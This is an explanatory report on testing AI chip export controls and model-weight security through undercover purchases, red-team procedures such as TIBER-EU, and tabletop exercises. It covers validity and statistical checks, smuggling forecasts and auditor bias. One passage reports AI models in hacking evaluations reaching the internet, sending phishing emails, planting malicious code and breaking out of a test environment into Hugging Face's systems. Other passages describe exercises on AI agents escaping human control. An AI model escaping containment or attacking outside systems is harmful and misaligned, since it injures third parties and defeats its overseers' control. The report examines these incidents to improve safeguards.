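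DLA said its existing policies would have required extra steps for working firearms or aircraft, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon fixing problems that let fake federal agency get $1.2 million*. The test therefore doesn't show that an impostor could have obtained either.

GAO made four recommendations and lists all of them as implemented. DLA now requires every participating federal agency to sign an agreement and to have a senior executive appoint a coordinator in writing, which gives the approval office someone to contact other than the applicant. DLA also retrained warehouse staff. Between December 2017 and March 2018, its inspector general ran seven probes of the new procedures and judged the procedures effective, though how much that proves depends on how demanding the probes were.

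### No public equivalent for AI chips

As of late 2026, no government appears to have published a comparable undercover test of AI chip controls. The evidence on chips comes from audits, prosecutions, journalism and searches of trade records. Prosecutors use undercover agents, but their stings target particular suspects, so they don't measure how ordinary sellers and officials treat a stranger, as a test would.

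Cost is one obstacle, because a server with eight leading AI chips can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, many times what GAO spent on all its purchases in 2009. Investigators could stop at a confirmed quote, as GAO did with the oscilloscope, but that would not test the checks at payment or delivery. They could use dummy servers to test customs, but a convincing dummy might need help from the manufacturer, whose own sales staff may be among the people being tested. Somebody inside the company would have to know about the test and keep it secret from everyone else there.

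### How banks test live systems in secret

European financial regulators have a procedure for testing controls undercover. The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) in 2018. It sets out how a bank or other financial firm should let a red team, people authorised to act as the adversary, attack its working systems.

A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and manages its risks, but the staff who defend the firm's systems are not told, so they respond as they would on any other day. A separate intelligence team studies who might attack the firm and how, and writes scenarios from its findings. The red team bases its attack on those scenarios and tries to reach agreed targets in the systems that support the firm's most important functions. A test manager from the supervising authority follows the whole process.

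Dividing the work this way reduces two kinds of bias. A red team that wrote its own scenarios might favour the techniques it knows best, while a firm that wrote them might choose attacks it already knows how to stop. The red team attacks the firm's live systems because a copy built for testing may lack the forgotten accounts and hurried changes that real attackers exploit.

If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it help, such as a working login, so that the test also reaches the inner defences. The final report has to record that help, or readers would conclude that the red team had broken through a barrier that in fact held.

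After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened, and both sides go through the attack step by step. The firm then writes a repair plan. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has since made this type of test compulsory for selected financial firms, normally at least every three years. Its detailed rules require the active attack to last at least 12 weeks.

The procedure would suit an AI developer that wants to test the protection of its model weights, because one company can authorise an attack on most of the systems involved. Export controls are harder to test this way because a chip may pass through a manufacturer, several resellers and two customs services, none of which can consent for the others. GAO's 2009 test still resembled TIBER-EU in some ways. GAO got its intelligence from agencies and court records, and foreign police acted as informed insiders. But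 the test had no repair plan, and nobody involved had the power to demand one.

### Keeping the test from causing harm

A realistic test can do real damage, so its organisers need written authorisation that names the systems, people and countries in scope. Isolation limits the harm if something goes wrong. GAO used dummies in 2009, so a lost parcel would not have given anyone a working missile part. The organisers also need to agree beforehand on stop rules, which are conditions for ending the test, such as any contact with an outside system or the loss of the activity log. Someone outside the red team should have the power to apply these rules.

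Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking abilities in 2026. The tests were conducted with Irregular, a start-up that evaluates models for leading developers. The developers attributed the incidents to a misconfigured test environment. Irregular said that the incidents involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor a sophisticated attack, and that it had no open issues.

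Three competing developers depended on the same contractor, Irregular, for their tests, which exposed all three to a common-cause failure. A map that showed the tests as three independent safeguards would miss this. The contractor's other customers may also have been exposed. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer. Hiring a second contractor would reduce the danger only if it did not copy the same configuration. It would be cheaper for each developer to confirm for itself, before every test, that the environment cannot reach the internet.

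Two other incidents that year had different causes, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed an Anthropic model internet access during an evaluation, and the model sent phishing emails to real software developers and planted malicious code in a real project. The organisers needed tighter limits on what the model could do online. Checking the isolation would not have helped, because the test did not rely on it. In the other, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Preventing harm from such an escape requires monitoring outside the test environment. Stop rules for AI models also have to work automatically, since a model can send many messages before a person reads the first.

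Irregular later published findings from its own investigation but did not give the total number of incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts objected to the gaps. A contractor's other customers need that information quickly, because the same fault may affect tests they are still running. Developers could require in their contracts that the contractor warn all its customers, so that one incident is enough to stop the other tests.

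## Designing and running a scenario exercise

In a scenario exercise, also called a tabletop exercise, people play roles, receive information about an invented crisis and decide how to respond. The exercise can test what officials would do after discovering that chips were missing, and whether they would know who could search a warehouse abroad. An undercover purchase can show that a false buyer gets past a seller, but it can't test how officials would respond afterward.

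### Three exercises for European governments

The most relevant recent exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The sessions used RAND's "Day After" method, in which players respond to a crisis over two turns.

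In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so the ministers could put pressure on the company. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same capabilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it. The ministers lost their leverage because nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded.

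Shamir and colleagues say six issues dominated the sessions, but they list seven. Players debated when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, and whether to act against a developer that the state had promoted. They had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks, so they depended on the developer's possibly biased account. They also discussed how to prevent misuse of the open-weight model, how to protect critical infrastructure, how to turn the crisis into lasting institutional reform, and whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely.

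The exercise was about cyber misuse, but some of its lessons probably also apply to chips and stolen weights. If weights were stolen, a government would face much the same problem as in the second turn, because the developer couldn't withdraw the thief's copy. The first turn also exposed a possible single point of failure, since a developer that misjudged or concealed its model's risks would have misled the whole cabinet. The officials wanted independent technical experts and agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis. Without those thresholds, they had spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding.

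### Earlier games about chips and AI competition

Older games dealt more directly with chips. CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes an online game that the think tank ran in April 2021 with 30 people from government, industry and civil society. CNAS wanted to know how China might gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without starting a war. The scenario opened in January 2025, when corrupted code had halted three TSMC factories for two months and nobody knew whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

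Three teams played the United States, China and Taiwan over four turns, each representing a year. They had to name a target and an intended effect for each action. CNAS staff used a simplified model of the chip industry to decide which actions succeeded, and added random events.

In the game, the American players overlooked their dependence on Taiwan's cooperation. They assumed that Taiwan would go along with their plans, and the moves they made alone achieved little, according to CNAS. Taiwan wanted to remain the dominant chipmaker because it considered that position essential to its survival. CNAS concluded that neither the United States nor Taiwan could stop Chinese coercion alone, and that China could exploit their differences. But CNAS ran the game only once and calls the outcome "merely indicative". The game also took place before the October 2022 chip controls, so it tested the concentration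 of chipmaking in Taiwan, not the controls.

RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* reports a similar exercise with US officials, congressional staff and companies that rely on chips. The players found no good short-term response to the disruption that would follow a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. RAND cautions that the exercise produced no definitive results, but the finding is consistent with the industry's dependence on TSMC.

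Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to develop advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Theft of model weights or other secrets was among the most common events. Conflicts over computing power and Taiwan also recurred, and players sometimes broke agreements. The frequency of theft shows that players found it attractive under the game's rules, not that real thieves would succeed as often. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had records for only 17 of the games and acknowledge that the facilitators' views may have biased the findings.

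As of late 2026, no organisation appears to have published an exercise devoted to weight theft, compute monitoring or AI chip export controls, though private ones may exist. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held an exercise on an AI security incident with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, and Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes this as standard practice.

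### Choosing the question and the players

An exercise meant to test a regime should answer one question, which the designers can take from their map. "Could BIS stop a delivery within three days if a foreign customer could not account for its chips?" is specific enough, because the players' actions will answer it. "Are we ready for an AI crisis?" is too broad, and questions like it usually lead to recommendations for better coordination that don't say who should coordinate.

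Broad questions make sense when nobody understands the problem well. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran four two-hour Day After sessions about AI agents that escape human control and attack infrastructure. They wanted to learn which issues players would struggle with, which capabilities they would want and which plans they would wish somebody had written. The answers ranged from how to identify the attacker to how the public would react. They were useful for deciding what to study next, but the sessions did not measure how well any particular safeguard worked.

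The players should include the people who would hold each power in a real crisis. In one of Smith and colleagues' groups, all 11 players were current or former US government officials. In another, only one of the 12 was, and nine were junior analysts. Analysts may think of good options, but they can't show whether officials know their agency's legal powers. Even the right officials may behave differently in a game than they would at work.

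If players keep asking the facilitator what an absent company or ministry would do, the organisers have left out an important participant. In exercises on chips and model weights, the missing participant is likely to be a company, because sellers, cloud firms and developers hold most of the evidence.

### Writing the scenario and playing the adversary

Designers write the opening crisis and prepare pieces of new information, often called injects, to release at set times. Each inject should give the players a reason to reconsider their decisions. In the first turn of Smith and colleagues' sessions, nobody knew who had launched the attack. Some players suspected China and wanted to act forcefully against it, while others suspected a rogue AI and wanted China's help to contain it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government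 that had already mobilised against China would have found it hard to ask for its help.

Designers can easily make the evidence in an exercise too clear. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a simulation in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. They had to decide how far to trust the intelligence before they could respond. If no player in an exercise asks for confirmation of a report, the designers may have made the evidence more certain than it would be in a real incident.

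Deadlines also need to be explicit, because otherwise a disagreement about timing can look like a disagreement about policy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions about US–China competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI often defined as able to match people at every intellectual task. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

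A session can also run out of time before the effects of a move appear. In written testimony to a House select committee, Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick describe a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the players completed only two quick moves, covering six days of war. In the second move, the China team banned exports of older types of chips to the United States. Six days is far too short to show what the ban would do to American industry.

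A team playing the adversary makes an exercise harder to predict. In the Day After sessions, designers write both turns beforehand, which makes it easier to compare groups but means a good decision in the first turn can't change the events of the second. The China team in the CNAS game could respond to what the other teams did. An adversary team needs a goal, a budget and only the information a real adversary would have. It is a sign of trouble if the team keeps trying a route after the other players have blocked it, or if a facilitator overrules its successful moves to keep to the planned story. An AI model can also play the adversary, though Wolfe found in *Playing the Adversary* that one was poor at modelling leaders' psychology.

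### Recording the decisions and reviewing them

Notetakers should record who made each decision, when, on what evidence and under what legal power. They should also record any information that players asked for and could not get. If the notes contain only the final decisions, nobody can later tell whether a delay came from missing evidence or from confusion about who was in charge. Having two notetakers work separately is an easy check. If they disagree about who made a decision, the players may also have been unsure who made it.

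Smith and colleagues' sessions ended with the facilitator asking players to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also worked backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. In a test of a regime, the adversary team should then reveal what it did and which safeguards hindered it. The review has failed if nobody is responsible for acting on its lessons. SecurityWeek reported that CISA planned to act on the lessons of its 2024 exercise by putting them into a playbook for AI security incidents and testing the playbook in a second exercise.

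Repeating an exercise with different people helps to distinguish a weakness in the regime from one player's mistake. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants of a scenario about AI and biological threats. Its recurring findings therefore have a firmer basis than findings from CNAS's single game. Runs are easiest to compare when the scenario stays the same. Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, so some differences between their groups may have come from those changes.

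### A worked example across all three regimes

This example is invented. An overseas cloud firm has bought 40,000 controlled AI chips, and a leading developer stores a copy of its model weights at the firm's data centre. The sales contract requires the chips to send regular signed reports of their location. The exercise tests only whether any safeguard independent of the cloud firm will still work if the firm fails or cheats.

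In the first turn, inspectors can find only 28,000 of the chips. Before play begins, the control team, which runs the exercise, writes down what has happened to the other 12,000. The firm has 3,000 in storage for legitimate reasons. The remaining 9,000 are in a warehouse in a third country, and the adversary team needs ten days to move them to a restricted company. The adversary team also has an accomplice inside the cloud firm. It wins if it delivers the 9,000 chips or obtains a complete copy of the weights. Settling these facts in advance prevents the control team from changing them later to rescue the players.

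The players representing BIS, the host government, the chip seller, the cloud firm and the developer sit in separate rooms and communicate through messages that the control team logs. If they shared a room, the developer would hear about the missing chips without anyone deciding to tell it.

| Turn | Who must decide | Evidence | Deadline | Result that would reveal a single point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
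| 1. Day 1: inspectors find 28,000 of 40,000 chips | BIS: whether to block the next delivery. Host government: whether to search other warehouses | Seller's invoices and serial numbers; the inspectors' count; the firm's explanation | Day 4, when the next delivery leaves | Nobody can test the firm's explanation without using the firm's own records |
| 2. Day 6: location reports from the site stop | Seller: whether to suspend sales and support. Host government: whether to enter the site | The last location reports; the site's power use; the firm's account of the fault | Day 8 | Only the host government can enter, it refuses, and no other evidence shows whether the chips are still there |
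| 3. Day 8: the developer finds signs that someone copied its weights | Developer: whether to cut off the site and whom to warn. BIS: whether to restrict transfers of the model | Storage access logs; records of data leaving the site; a list of who held the keys | 12 hours | One administrator's account could alter the inventory, stop the location reports and open the weights |

In the first turn, BIS can block a delivery from the United States but can't simply search a foreign warehouse. The BIS players should have only as many officers as the agency could actually send, since CNAS describes it as under-resourced. They might learn more by asking the seller whether anyone has sent in a missing chip for repair, which would give them a clue independent of the cloud firm. If such records exist but the players take too long to ask for them, the inventory check is a weak link. If no independent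 records exist, the check depends entirely on the firm's honesty.

The players also have to consider innocent explanations for the missing location reports in the second turn, such as a network fault. Normal power use would suggest that the machines were still running, though it would not identify the user. But if the power readings reach the host government through the same network as the location reports, one fault could stop both. This would be a common-cause failure, and players would be wrong to count the readings as a separate safeguard. Players who wait for the cloud firm to explain the missing reports let the firm decide whether the alarm matters.

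The players cannot recover a stolen copy of the weights in the third turn, so the control team should check when the developer first heard of trouble at the site. By that turn, BIS has known about the missing chips for seven days. If it told nobody outside government, the developer lost a week in which it could have removed its weights. Export controls and weight security would each look sound if examined separately, because the failure would be that BIS did not warn the developer.

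BIS might also have to decide whether to restrict transfers of the model itself. No general licence requirement for weights remains, but the government can still impose one on a single company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. International access to the more widely used of the two resumed on 1 July 2026, with tighter safeguards. In the exercise, a similar letter could keep the developer from sending its weights to other overseas sites, but it would not affect the copy already taken.

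If the adversary team wins, the control team can test whether compromising the administrator's account was enough by itself. To do this, it replays the exercise with only the account compromised and every other safeguard working as designed. The replay is necessary because the players in the first run may also have waited too long or failed to warn each other. If the adversary team still wins, the account is a single point of failure; otherwise, the original defeat required a second failure as well. The result may differ between regimes, since one account might be enough to copy the weights but not to get 9,000 chips past customs.

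## Checking whether the findings can be trusted

A well-run test can still give a wrong answer about a regime. A finding is reliable if a second team would reach it too. It has construct validity if the test measured the safeguard it was meant to, and internal validity if a weakness in the regime caused the result, rather than the test itself. It has external validity if it also holds outside the exercise, against real smugglers and thieves. A finding can have one of these properties and lack the rest. For example, two teams that check for chips by counting the same boxes will agree even if the boxes are empty, so their count is reliable but doesn't show whether the chips are there.

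### Four ways for a finding to fail

Two analysts can check the reliability of a map by rating the same routes without consulting each other, but simple percentages exaggerate how well they agree. Suppose each analyst rates 80% of the routes as open, and they agree on 80% of them. If they had guessed in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

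(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Zero would mean the analysts agreed no more than they would by guessing, and 1 would mean perfect agreement, so they agree much less than the 80% suggests. Nobody can calculate this figure for the CSIS smuggling map because its ratings are one analyst's judgement.

A criminal case over AI servers illustrates a failure of construct validity, where a check doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a senior vice president, with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The company's compliance team had counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to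 China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. If that is true, the team counted objects that looked like servers, and a second team would probably have reached the same total.

A better check would examine the chip itself. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS choose chips at random from a registry and require their owners to mail them in at short notice. Staff would scan each chip to identify it and look for tampering. A dummy chip would be much less likely to pass, but the scan would show only that the owner could hand over the chip, not who had been using it.

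Internal validity is hard to establish when a test runs only once. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game about a Taiwan Strait crisis that George Mason University hosted in December 2023. A human team and GPT-4 each played the American leadership in the same scenario, while a human team played China against both. China backed down against the human American team but attacked two Taiwanese island groups when it faced GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones suggest that the human American team's more aggressive signals influenced China's choices.

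They also give reasons to doubt this explanation. Americans played China and may have projected their own thinking onto it. The organisers did not fully separate the China players from the human team's discussions, and the game had no robust control. With one run on each side, nobody can tell whether China reacted to the AI's caution or to something its players had overheard.

How well a finding applies to the real problem depends on how closely the test resembles it. The sellers that GAO deceived in 2009 mostly offered cheap items, so the result may not apply to AI servers, whose makers have more reason to investigate a buyer.

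### Whether a game can predict

Wargame researchers disagree about whether games can predict events or only generate hypotheses. The sceptics point out that a game follows only one of many possible paths, that its players risk nothing, and that its designers build their own assumptions into the rules. They would treat a game's outcome as a hypothesis to test by other means.

There is some evidence that acting out a conflict helps predict what the parties will decide. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared forecasting methods on six real conflicts. Game theorists were right 37% of the time and people using unaided judgement 28%, but groups who acted out the conflict reached the real decision 64% of the time. However, these conflicts had known parties and a short list of possible outcomes. In an exercise about chip smuggling, the designers may not know who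 the smugglers are, and the smugglers can choose among many routes.

The dispute matters less for some findings than for others. If nobody in an exercise has the legal power to enter a warehouse, the organisers can confirm the gap by reading the law, without relying on the game to predict anything. A claim that officials would take six days to respond is a forecast, so it needs support from repeated games and preferably from records of how long officials took in real cases.

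### What a run of failures proves

A safeguard that stops ten attempts out of ten may still fail fairly often. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. If 30 attempts all fail, it could be as high as about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit well above about 20 attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

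A 10% success rate for attacks is little reassurance to a developer protecting its model weights, because a thief who could make 20 independent attempts at that rate would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally difficult. Ten purchases under the same cover story may all fail because of one clumsy detail, which makes them closer to one attempt than to ten. GAO succeeded in all 12 of its purchases, but it did not choose its sellers at random, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of sellers would supply a false buyer. If it had, the same arithmetic, applied to successes instead of failures, would have put that share at 78% or more with 95% confidence.

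CNAS used this reasoning to work out how many chips BIS would have to inspect. If smugglers had taken 10,000 of the one million controlled chips abroad, each random inspection would have a 1% chance of selecting a missing one. BIS would need about 229 inspections for a 90% chance of selecting at least one. To have that chance in every six-month period, it would need about 460 a year.

Those figures depend on the check's construct validity, because they assume that an inspector always recognises a missing chip. If owners could deceive the inspector half the time, BIS would need twice as many inspections. If a dummy always passed, as dummies allegedly did in August 2025, no number of inspections would be enough.

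### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Two teams that search the same system separately can estimate how many flaws they have both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its ten imply a total of 20:

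12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

This estimate will usually be too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. Suppose a system has ten easy flaws that each team finds 90% of the time and 20 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. Each team would find about 11 flaws, with about eight in common, and the formula would give a total of about 15, half the true total of 30. The error is larger when the teams have the same training and tools. If the teams divide the work between them, they will have too little overlap and the estimate will be too high.

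The estimate also depends on what counts as the same flaw. If a reviewer decides that only five of the shared flaws match, the estimate rises from 20 to 24. The reviewer should therefore set the matching rule before seeing the lists. Under any rule, the estimate leaves out flaws outside the scope of both searches.

Planting known flaws is a more direct check on a team's skill. The organisers might hide ten flaws in a test copy of a system. If the team finds eight of them along with 12 real flaws, it appears to find about 80% of flaws, so the real total would be about 15. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, which the organisers cannot know for certain. Even a team that found all ten could be missing up to 26% of similar flaws, by the same calculation as for ten failed attempts. The organisers need a complete list of the planted flaws so they can remove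 them all afterwards.

### Control runs and written commitments

Officials in an exercise may halt a delivery of chips only because they expect something to go wrong, and the organisers could mistake this for good judgement. A control run can expose the problem. The organisers randomly assign some groups to a scenario with missing chips and others to one in which every chip is accounted for. If eight of ten groups halt the delivery when chips are missing and seven of ten do so when none are, the players can hardly tell a real problem from a normal delivery. Similarly, a seller who refuses every stranger has not detected the false buyers, so an undercover purchasing programme can send in some honest buyers as a control.

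Before the test, organisers should commit in writing to what they are testing, how many attempts they will make, when they will stop and what would count as a failure. Otherwise they can search the results for something striking and report only that. Suppose a team examines 20 sound safeguards, and its method has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that described only the false alarm would look convincing. Unexpected findings are still worth reporting, but as ideas for the next test.

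A finding that an attack is possible needs less protection of this sort. If a red team copies a complete set of model weights, it has proved that theft was possible under the test conditions, however many attempts it made before. The number of attempts does matter if the team wants to say how likely theft is.

### How well the smuggling forecasts did

Researchers can backtest a forecast by comparing it with what happened. Grunewald and Aird published their forecast of chip smuggling in October 2023, and CNAS published its working paper later that month. The CNAS paper built on its authors' earlier research, so the two do not confirm each other. Harithas's smuggling map followed in April 2024.

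The Super Micro case is the largest available comparison. According to Converge Digest, prosecutors say the defendants diverted $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Assuming each server held eight chips and cost between $300,000 and $500,000, that would be roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes a smaller case, in which four people allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor to send hundreds of Nvidia chips from the United States to China.

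| Forecast | Later allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale smugglers would buy from many distributors, or in bulk from Nvidia or server makers | A Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro | Hit |
| Chips would travel through third countries, probably from a list of ten that included Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan | Servers went through Southeast Asia and Taiwan | Hit, but an easy one |
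| Smugglers could obtain 5,500 chips in 2025, with an interval of 150 to 200,000 | Perhaps 8,000 to 14,000 chips in a few weeks | Inside a very wide interval |
| In the two main scenarios, companies in third countries would place the orders | Janford Realtor bought chips inside the United States | Miss, on a small scale |
| In the same scenarios, front or shell companies would deceive the seller | A senior executive of the server maker directed the buyer's orders | Mostly a miss |
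| Smugglers would use some of the 11 tactics on the 2024 map | Conspirators showed dummy servers to inspectors | Miss: not one of the 11 |

What Grunewald and Aird missed is more useful than what they got right. They mentioned that someone inside Nvidia might take a bribe or ignore warning signs, but they did not build their main scenarios around it. Stricter customer checks, one of the measures they wanted to investigate further, would do little if a senior person at the seller were helping the buyer.

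The forecast of quantity is hard to score because it applied only if governments took no new countermeasures, and BIS later tightened its rules. Grunewald and Aird also estimated a chance of about 20% that smugglers would obtain more than 25,000 chips in 2025. The prosecutions do not show whether this happened. Even a clear answer would be only one result, and it takes many forecasts to test whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate.

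Prosecutions are also a biased sample, since they include only schemes that investigators discovered. Investigators may have read the same forecasts and so looked harder at the countries on the list. If half of all schemes pass through those countries, and investigators catch 30% of these but only 5% of the rest, about 86% of prosecuted schemes would involve listed countries, making the list seem much more accurate than it is.

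Many of the allegations are also unproven. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). But the co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the remaining defendant is still at large. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a separate case that month, in which prosecutors charged a Californian with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers through third countries. If prosecutors prove the charge, it would be another case in which the forecast about third countries was correct.

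Hindsight makes old forecasts look more precise than they were. Grunewald and Aird used a Supermicro server as an example of how manufacturers package Nvidia chips, not as a prediction. Prosecutors also date the start of the Super Micro scheme to around October 2023 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026), so the forecasters may partly have been describing something already under way.

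A fairer backtest would have one person extract the predictions and set the scoring rules without reading the indictments, and another classify the cases without seeing the predictions. It would also compare the predictions with a simple forecast, such as a list of the busiest electronics ports near China, which would probably have covered most of the same countries.

### A game with an AI-played adversary

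George Mason University's National Security Institute held a game in November 2025 to test whether an AI model could play a hostile state convincingly. Wolfe published the results in June 2026. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance, and an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

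The institute's instructions gave the model Russian priorities, weights for institutions such as the defence ministry, and a penalty for escalation. The model had to use these to make a single national decision in each of five turns. The NATO players had 30 minutes to choose a response by majority. A gamemaster checked the model's output for obvious errors but did not rewrite its decisions.

Afterwards, the attachés and four Russia experts who had not taken part judged the model's realism and found its behaviour coherent. It combined military, economic, legal and media pressure while staying below the level of open war, and some of its moves divided the NATO players. For example, after Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations and staged media footage. Some players wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing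 the public argument.

The judges also found the model too rational. It made no nuclear threats, and its Russia had no logistical failures or corruption. It seemed to increase the pressure whatever NATO did, and it often failed to explain its choices. It also made factual mistakes that the gamemaster missed, such as offering Poland better terms on gas that Russia doesn't send there.

These judgements measure plausibility, which is weaker than accuracy. An expert can say that a move resembles past Russian behaviour, but not that Russia would have made it. Wolfe acknowledges that accuracy is hard to validate. She also writes that the model did well at creating the kind of realistic dilemmas a human team would produce, but she describes no run in which people played Russia, so the game offers no direct comparison. The escalation penalty rewarded caution, so the model's restraint may reflect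 the institute's instructions more than anything it had learned about Russia. Her report also gives about 24 hours for the whole game in one place and for each turn in another, which makes it hard to judge whether the pace was realistic.

The result supports using a model to produce difficult situations for players, with experts checking its facts. It does not support using a model to forecast what a state will do or to replace human adversaries. It also does not show that a model could play a chip smuggler, whose success may depend on the delays, bribes and mistakes that were missing from this game.

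A stronger test would have people play Russia in some runs and the model in others, then ask judges to identify which transcripts came from the model. Judges who were guessing would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be convincing evidence that they could tell the model from people. A model can also replay a scenario hundreds of times cheaply, but all those runs would share one model's habits, so their agreement would be weak evidence of how real adversaries behave.

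### Who runs the test

The people who pay for a test or carry it out often have an interest in the result. A sponsor can influence the result without falsifying anything, by choosing an easy question or excluding its own decisions from the test. The National Security Institute wrote the instructions for its AI adversary, ran the game and published the evaluation. Using outside experts reduced the conflict of interest, but the institute still decided how to combine their views.

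Companies have a more direct interest. AP reports that Nvidia called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. Nvidia may believe this, but it sells the chips and benefits if regulators think existing controls are enough.

A vendor that tests its own product can also choose which results to publish. A product that fails half of all demanding tests has a 97% chance of passing at least one of five, so a customer who sees only that one pass learns almost nothing. Registering every test in advance would let the customer ask about the other four.

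Outside testers can still give biased results if the organization being tested chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were often higher. When the researchers ran an experiment that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors reported much more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. Inspectors hired by chip sellers have the same incentive to report what their clients want. Personal ties can matter as much as fees. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that one auditor was staying with a buyer at the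 time of the August 2025 inspection, according to EconoTimes.

An independent tester still needs access, which the company under examination may control. In November 2026, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had given its investigation only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro said it had been responsive. A legal right to enter the company's premises and copy records would make the tester less dependent on its goodwill.

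Secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating a test. It is sometimes justified, because a full account of how a red team stole model weights would help a thief. But the number of attempts and successes rarely helps an attacker. GAO could have said how many dummy items it mailed abroad in 2009 without revealing how it packed them. Where even the numbers are sensitive, a second team with security clearance could repeat the test without seeing the first team's results. A regulator could then compare the two reports and publish how closely they agreed.

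## Tracing chips after sale: resellers, inspections and enforcement

In January 2004, GAO concluded that visits to foreign buyers by the Commerce Department, BIS's parent, gave only limited assurance that the buyers were using sensitive American goods properly. These visits, called post-shipment verifications, were made to confirm that licensed exports had arrived and that buyers were following the licence terms. They are one kind of end-use check. Officials can also check a buyer before approving a licence if they doubt that the buyer is genuine.

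Between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for dual-use exports to countries of concern such as China, India and Russia. It completed 428 checks there, equal to about 6% of the licences. If it had chosen licences at random, a company that diverted goods under five of them would have had about a 25% chance of facing a check (1 − 0.944⁵). But Commerce concentrated on the technologies that weapons programmes wanted most, so the chance was higher for those goods and lower for others.

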